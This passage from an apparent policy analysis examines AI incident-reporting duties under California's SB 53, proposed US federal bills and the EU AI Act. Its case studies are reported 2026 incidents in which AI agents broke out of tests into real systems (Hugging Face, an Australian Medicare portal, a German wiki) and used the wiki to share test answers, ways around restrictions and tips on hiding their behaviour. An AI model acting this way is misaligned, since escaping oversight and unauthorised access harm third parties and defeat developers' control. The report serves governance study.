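The deception must also take place outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

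The hardest condition to satisfy is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that an agent that can hack on its own could do more damage, but point out that the same is true of most capability improvements. They also think this breach was far from causing mass casualties. The attorney general could reply that evading control and launching an unsupervised cyberattack are both on the act's list of catastrophic conduct. The act sets no baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so either reading is possible.

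A developer may also lack the information needed to apply these conditions before a report is due. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a report to California would have been due by 4 August. METR's findings about the agents' motive came out on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce such information, but the current laws require a developer to have it before the duty to report applies.

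California would not have learned much from a report in any case. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether staff had seen similar incidents. The state's form has no specific question on any of these. OpenAI's voluntary technical report covered several of them and was far more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required.

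### The first alleged violation

SB 53 can also penalise a developer that has no incident to report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Breaking any of these rules carries the same maximum penalty of $1 million.

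The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

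OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

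The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nine months later, it sought penalties over the Hugging Face breach under unfair competition law. Those penalties are, per violation, 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53.

The dispute points to a weakness in a law that makes voluntary frameworks binding. The developer writes the rules, so it can benefit from leaving them vague. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a similar complaint that the act only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it. In his view, a violation would have been embarrassing because it is so easy to comply.

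### What general law adds

Some incidents that fall outside SB 53 trigger other disclosure rules. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm.

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. A company that takes a month to decide can therefore disclose more than a month after detection. The incident must be material to the company's own investors, so a large developer whose agent breaks into a small company's systems may not have to disclose the break-in, even if it is a disaster for the small company. The rule does not apply to privately held developers.

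All 50 states have laws that require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. This duty falls mainly on the company whose systems were breached, which in July was Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the agents had taken only software or test answers, these laws would not have required either company to notify anyone.

Criminal law covers the break-in, not the failure to disclose it. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose agents acted without instructions. Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. That argument would be stronger if staff had seen earlier warnings, as OpenAI's staff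 had in May and June. A developer worried about prosecution therefore has a reason not to publish a full timeline.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, for example by hiding known security weaknesses. This power makes false reassurance risky, but it does not create a general duty to report. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors or consumers, or falls under an industry-specific rule.

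### Proposals for wider duties

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses national reporting systems partly by whether they cover near misses and whether officials have published records of specific incidents. SB 53 covers near misses poorly. Its deception category includes some warning signs, but developers do not have to report an incident in which a model almost causes a disaster without deceiving anyone. The annual summaries will not describe individual incidents, because the act requires the state to aggregate them.

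Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn about AI risks from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to revise the list, since an event that is surprising today may be routine and well understood in two years.

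They emphasize unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, as was the case at OpenAI. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a mandatory system for incidents after deployment, which would leave out many events in a developer's own tests.

Two bills in the House of Representatives would create federal duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the first, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 25 June 2026, before the breach. It would require developers to report to the Commerce Department when a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or gain unauthorised access to systems. The bill exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately provoked in a test, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not suggest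 how it would act in production. This exemption probably would not have covered the breach, because OpenAI had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.

Moran's bill also covers near misses, but only if a serious risk to national security or public safety was likely to materialise and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. An agent's attempt to shut down a power grid would count if it failed only because the grid happened to be offline for maintenance, but not if the developer's monitor blocked it. The distinction makes sense because luck will not reliably prevent the next incident, although the blocked attempt could still be reportable as an attempt to gain unauthorised access.

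Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. It keeps California's four categories but drops the requirement that tampering with weights or loss of control cause death or injury. It would also override the reporting rules in all three state laws, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique from the Canary Institute.

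| Law or bill | Status | Deadline | Reportable without harm | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
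| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | Bill | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Evading oversight, unauthorised access, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | $2 million, with each day a separate offence |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Tampering with weights, loss of control, and deception as in California | $1 million, with each day a separate violation |

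The events before the breach show how much reporting deadlines and definitions of a reportable incident matter. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If OpenAI had been required to report this, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. A seven-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were responsible.

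A broader definition of a reportable incident would have gained more time than a shorter deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorised internet access that one of its teams noticed in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June even under California's deadline, about a month before the attack. Moran's bill would probably have covered that access. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads the phrase to include any escape from a test environment and asks Congress to say so explicitly. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the phrase clearly covers even the July breach.

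An early report would have helped only if officials could act on it. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department demand records and testimony to check whether a developer had complied. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for giving the department no comparable power to investigate incidents. It contrasts this with US aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. It also warns that if developers had to report every escape, they could reduce the number of reports either by training models not to escape or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to escape only when nobody is watching.

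The FRONTIER Act would also be hard to adapt. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes, the regulator could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law. Moran's bill avoids this problem by letting the Commerce Department set thresholds based on capabilities.

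In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

### Cost, trade secrets and self-incrimination

Broader duties would mean more reports, and writing them takes engineers away from dealing with the incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the administrative burden could cause further failures. Some facts are also hard to establish quickly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the number of users harmed as an example, and suggests making such details optional at first or leaving them for a later report.

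Arnold and Llerena also suggest a brief initial notice, followed by a fuller account after the developer has dealt with the incident. OpenAI's July explanation of the agents' motive turned out to be incomplete, which supports this approach. Moran's bill would require developers to send updates as they learn more, whereas SB 53 only permits them to. The number of reports might be manageable, since even a small office could read a short report on each of the 80 or so incidents that California alleges at OpenAI.

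The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have another answer to concerns about cost. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to substantial spending on AI development spares smaller innovators. That is true of the bill's requirements for audits and published safety frameworks, but its duty to report incidents applies to anyone who trains a model above the computing limit, regardless of spending or revenue.

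Trade secrets are a better reason to keep incident reports confidential than not to file them. All three state laws exempt them from public records requests, and both federal bills restrict access to them. The reports could still leak. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that attackers might exploit the reporting system itself, and recommends strong guarantees of confidentiality and protection against tampering. But confidentiality also limits public discussion. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of rival developers, quickly identified important questions about the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it in public.

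Self-incrimination, the risk Hoefer described, is a harder problem. To address this, aviation usually grants immunity from discipline to people who voluntarily and promptly report a near miss, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. GovAI's proposed safe harbours follow similar reasoning.

Moran's bill would make reporting compulsory but restrict the use of the reports. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. The government could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for the incident if the evidence came from elsewhere, such as its original logs.

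This protection would not cover blog posts. California has already used OpenAI's public statements against it, so under Moran's bill a cautious developer would have a legal reason to tell the government everything and the public as little as possible. Officials would learn more about incidents, but customers and investors might learn less, which would weaken the reputational penalty.

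## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents since August 2025, five months before California did. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted a reporting duty for general-purpose AI. The EU's regulator could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the regulator about the breach by that date, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

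### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places this duty on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of a code of practice on Article 55's duties, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

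These companies must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The report must include possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which quotes the relevant article of the Act.

Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

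- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must have happened, so a near miss does not count. Hacking is not itself a listed harm, so if an agent breaks into a company's servers, the break-in is a serious incident only if it causes one, for example by damaging the company's property or exposing personal data in breach of EU privacy law. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. For example, the Act does not say how much damage makes harm to property "serious".

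The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers serious incident reporting by providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment tools. It describes reporting as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that these providers' obligations come from Article 73. The guidance does not cover Article 55, so a developer deciding whether to report under that article can use it only by analogy.

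### Deadlines in the code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how many days companies have to report a serious incident, but the code of practice does for those that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

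| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

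The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because other organisations may still be able to defend themselves against an ongoing attack.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, ten days before California's. If the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service also counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. But the code does not define a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI could have argued that the takeover harmed nobody.

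The table also shows that the code gives cybersecurity breaches their own five-day deadline, although Article 3(49) of the Act does not list them as a harm. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's own. On a strict reading, the deadline therefore applies only to breaches that also cause a harm on the Act's list. It could also be read to cover other breaches, on the grounds that the experts would not have written a deadline for breaches unless they expected companies to report them.

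### What a report must contain

In its initial report, the developer must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence linking it to the incident. The developer must also describe what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. It records anything it does not yet know. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

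The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns that the developer has found while monitoring released models. These can include near misses, which do not trigger a report of their own.

A complete report on the Hugging Face breach would have included several details missing from OpenAI's public documents, such as the exact instructions OpenAI gave its agents and a chain of events that could have reached back to late May. But the AI Office must treat these reports as confidential, so the public might not have learned those details.

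The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the code's list of required information. The Commission wanted the template to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). act legal noticed that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives a report without a root cause analysis may be unable to tell from the form whether the analysis is late or not yet due.

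To make reporting less risky for developers, the code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This protection is much weaker than the ban on using reports for enforcement in Moran's bill in the US Congress. An analysis by act legal compares this approach to the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, and says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

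### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory once the Office's full powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now request information, request access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still describes informal technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

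Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

These fines, unlike California's, are large enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier worked example, a developer with a 20 per cent chance of being found out would find public reporting cheaper than concealment if the penalty for concealment were above $20 million. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, 3 per cent of turnover exceeds that amount for any company with a turnover above about $670 million. At a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $470 million,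 which only a company with a turnover above about $16 billion could face. The Commission may impose much less than these maximum fines. But reports to the AI Office are confidential, so a smaller fine might be enough.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

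Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could do no more than issue fines because it could not restrict models from the European market. The Commission's own list contradicts this, although it describes a request to the developer rather than a ban that the AI Office can carry out itself. Scannell also doubted that a restriction would matter if people could still reach the model on the internet. A market restriction may not address a breach during internal testing, because the developer could withdraw the model from sale and keep testing it.

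### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

There are three arguments that the Act did not require OpenAI to report the breach. One is based on the list of harms in Article 3(49). The breach killed and injured nobody, and OpenAI could deny that the breach caused serious harm to property.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, an analyst at the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. He points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. He also argues that Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market, and that the model involved was unreleased.

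Each of these arguments can be disputed. The agents accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, and if any contained personal data, the breach might have infringed fundamental rights. The code also lists cyberattacks among the events to report. Its signatories commit to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code defines to include development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so this commitment is better evidence of what OpenAI promised than of what the law required.

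The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. If the developer's intention is what counts, the test was internal research throughout, since OpenAI did not mean its agents to leave. The exemption ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers if it depends on where they acted. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes the second view and told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. The second reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the research.

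The argument that the model was unreleased is the weakest of the three in this case, because another model was also involved. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and that OpenAI had already released it in Europe, so the company had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The Commission also told MLex that even a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case.

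*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in October, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI had tested only its research prototype, it could have said that no model on the European market was involved. The case for reporting would then depend on the Commission's broad view of internal use, which no court appears to have tested.

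Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape from testing. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the rules through the code or guidance on Article 55. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison fits because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

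### What OpenAI reported, and what it did not

A Commission official said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, had informed the Commission before their incidents became public (TechTimes, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, 2026). If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to the breach.

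OpenAI was less forthcoming about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed a week later that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

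Euractiv presents this as a failure to do what EU rules require, but also acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was nothing to report. If the researchers are correct but the attack failed, it was probably a near miss under the Act's definition and still not reportable on its own. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious incidents. The evidence is also consistent with OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done in May.

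In September, the Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web, which cites Reuters. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's account is more likely to be right, because it names Thomas Regnier as the spokesperson who confirmed the filing. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived "without undue delay". He said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

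Outside researchers found both these incidents, and the code's deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. The code partly addresses this by committing signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and social media posts, and to tell outsiders how to report problems. These measures help only after someone else has found the incident.

### From voluntary documents to formal requests

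The AI Office first used its new powers within about five weeks of gaining them. By 7 September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. The Commission did not name the companies. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

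OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews's reporting. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen did not name the companies but said that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She had said on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

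By then the AI Office could read OpenAI's technical report and METR's review, but neither was written to answer a European regulator's questions. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Bloomberg in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission wanted to know, for example, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. OpenAI had not publicly named the four other services whose accounts its agents entered, so the public could not tell whether any was European, but the Commission can require OpenAI to name them.

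An incomplete answer to a formal request from the AI Office can also lead to a fine, whereas OpenAI could leave the services' names out of a blog post without breaking the Act. If OpenAI answered the AI Office mostly with public material and redacted documents, as California says it answered a subpoena, it would risk a penalty for that answer, whatever the Commission decided about the breach.

The public accounts still helped, because the AI Office could ask about particular events without having to discover them itself, which matters for a small office. But if the regulator questions only companies that publish their failures, other developers learn to keep quiet. The September requests reduced that danger because they went to more than 30 companies, very probably including some that had published nothing about their own incidents. A developer gains less by staying silent if it will be asked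 about its security anyway.

It is harder to say whether the voluntary documents delayed enforcement. The AI Office could not have compelled answers before 2 August, and it formally questioned the two companies by mid-October. Waiting for voluntary material therefore delayed it by at most about ten weeks, and it spent part of that time reading documents it would have needed anyway.

Several news reports described these requests as an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU "is investigating" both companies, and Constantin's article carried a similar headline. Legally, the Commission had not opened an investigation. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

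Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. On that theory, OpenAI's prompt report of the Hugging Face breach would be no defence, because the Commission would be asking whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger before running the test.

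## Incidents disclosed late: the German wiki, the Medicare portal and Gemini

OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach when its role was likely to come out anyway. Three other incidents in 2026 were easier to keep quiet. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May. The developers learned of each incident weeks before the public did, and in each case someone else reported it first.

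The Medicare dates below follow Australian time. Google has not given exact dates for Gemini, so its figures are ranges.

| | German wiki | Medicare portal | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident began | 24 May | 19 June | May |
| Developer knew | 21 June at the earliest | 12 August at the latest | Late July |
| Developer told the affected party | No known date | 10 September | No published date |
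| Public confirmation | 5 September | 24 September | 18 September |
| Days from incident to developer's knowledge | At least 28 | At most 54 | 52 to 91 |
| Days from knowledge to telling the affected party | Unknown | At least 29 | Unknown |
| Days from knowledge to public confirmation | At most 76 | At least 43 | 49 to 58 |
| Days from incident to public confirmation | 104 | 97 | 110 to 140 |

### The German wiki

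From 24 May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board to share test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding their behaviour. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents posted roughly 17,000 times there under more than 3,700 names, and about 1,000 times on other sites.

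Someone at OpenAI seems to have looked at the wiki in June. The software developer Simon Willison summarised a timeline from the researchers who later found the posts. It shows a surge of about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then none on 22 June. According to SiliconANGLE, a visitor on OpenAI's network in San Francisco had first browsed the site the day before the editing stopped. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, the shutdown did not last, because agents made a final burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

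A visit by an employee does not prove that the company's leaders knew. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. The two accounts could both be right if staff found the wiki in June and senior people heard about it later. Before the Hugging Face breach, information had also failed to get beyond one team.

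An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. But someone at OpenAI was apparently reading agents' messages on an outside website 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The leaders who let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July would have had good reason to want to know that.

Outsiders found the posts in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who had moved into AI research, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two colleagues used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that its moderator had deleted. Many of the agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

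OpenAI never had the control over this evidence that it would have had over the logs of an isolated server. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of discovery was well above zero, so if anyone at the company chose silence in the hope of avoiding discovery, it was a poor risk to take. But no regulator was looking, and the posts were on a public website for three months before the researchers found them.

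OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not comment on a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to share the report before publication, but OpenAI did not say whether it already knew about the wiki. The company confirmed the incident the next day.

Reuters also described a dispute inside OpenAI. Four people said that some of the company's investigators had wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. The spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. That denial is narrower than the allegation, which also concerned a wider inquiry and people outside the legal team.

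OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki earlier because the episode looked like another example of behaviour it had already documented in its research. It wrote that it had historically "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. By contrast, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it had compromised the security of two companies.

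OpenAI added that misalignment had started to affect the real world in new ways that year, and that the industry, OpenAI included, had no standard for reporting it. It promised a framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls the distinction between the two incidents "a real one", because only the Hugging Face breach had security consequences for a third party. That is debatable, because the researchers found that agents had also tried to tamper with the wiki itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description.

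Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said that the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, because it had filed a report on the wiki with the EU's AI Office. The AI Office could fine OpenAI from August, but Ryan and Casar, as members of the House minority, could not compel a reply. The contrast fits the idea that developers answer whoever can punish them, although the date of OpenAI's filing is not public and the filing may have come after the researchers' report.

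The people who looked after the affected sites may have been among the last to hear from OpenAI. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters in the second week of September that the company had not contacted him. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners, though it had said on 5 September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected less significantly. Reuters could not reach DseWiki's operator, whom OpenAI may have contacted instead of Leitner.

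By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, although the researchers had added ten more websites to their report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers had by then found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers cannot tell which company ran most of the agents. These finds are weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding more, but they show how much public knowledge of such incidents depended on what hobbyists had time to search for.

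### The Medicare statistics portal

The government agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the site and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

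OpenAI had given the agent in the Medicare portal incident an ordinary research task. In the Hugging Face breach and the Gemini intrusions, the developers were testing hacking skills, so some hacking was to be expected. The Medicare incident is therefore more worrying as a guide to how agents behave in everyday work, although the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The size of that review helps to explain why detection took up to 54 days, but not why OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

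OpenAI eventually emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The message contained the essential facts, but OpenAI sent it to an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency.

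Services Australia's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Checking the report and passing it upwards took up the rest of the fortnight before the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

| Period | Days | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | 1 | Nobody in government, because the email lay unread |
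| 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia, which was checking whether the flaw was real |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Services Australia, which had confirmed the flaw |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials as well |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for about two-thirds of the 43 days between its own record of the incident and the announcement, and its choice of inbox probably added a little to the remaining delay. But the government was slow too. The news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the bodies best placed to judge whether other agencies were at risk. Services Australia spent four days on its first checks, though these included a weekend.

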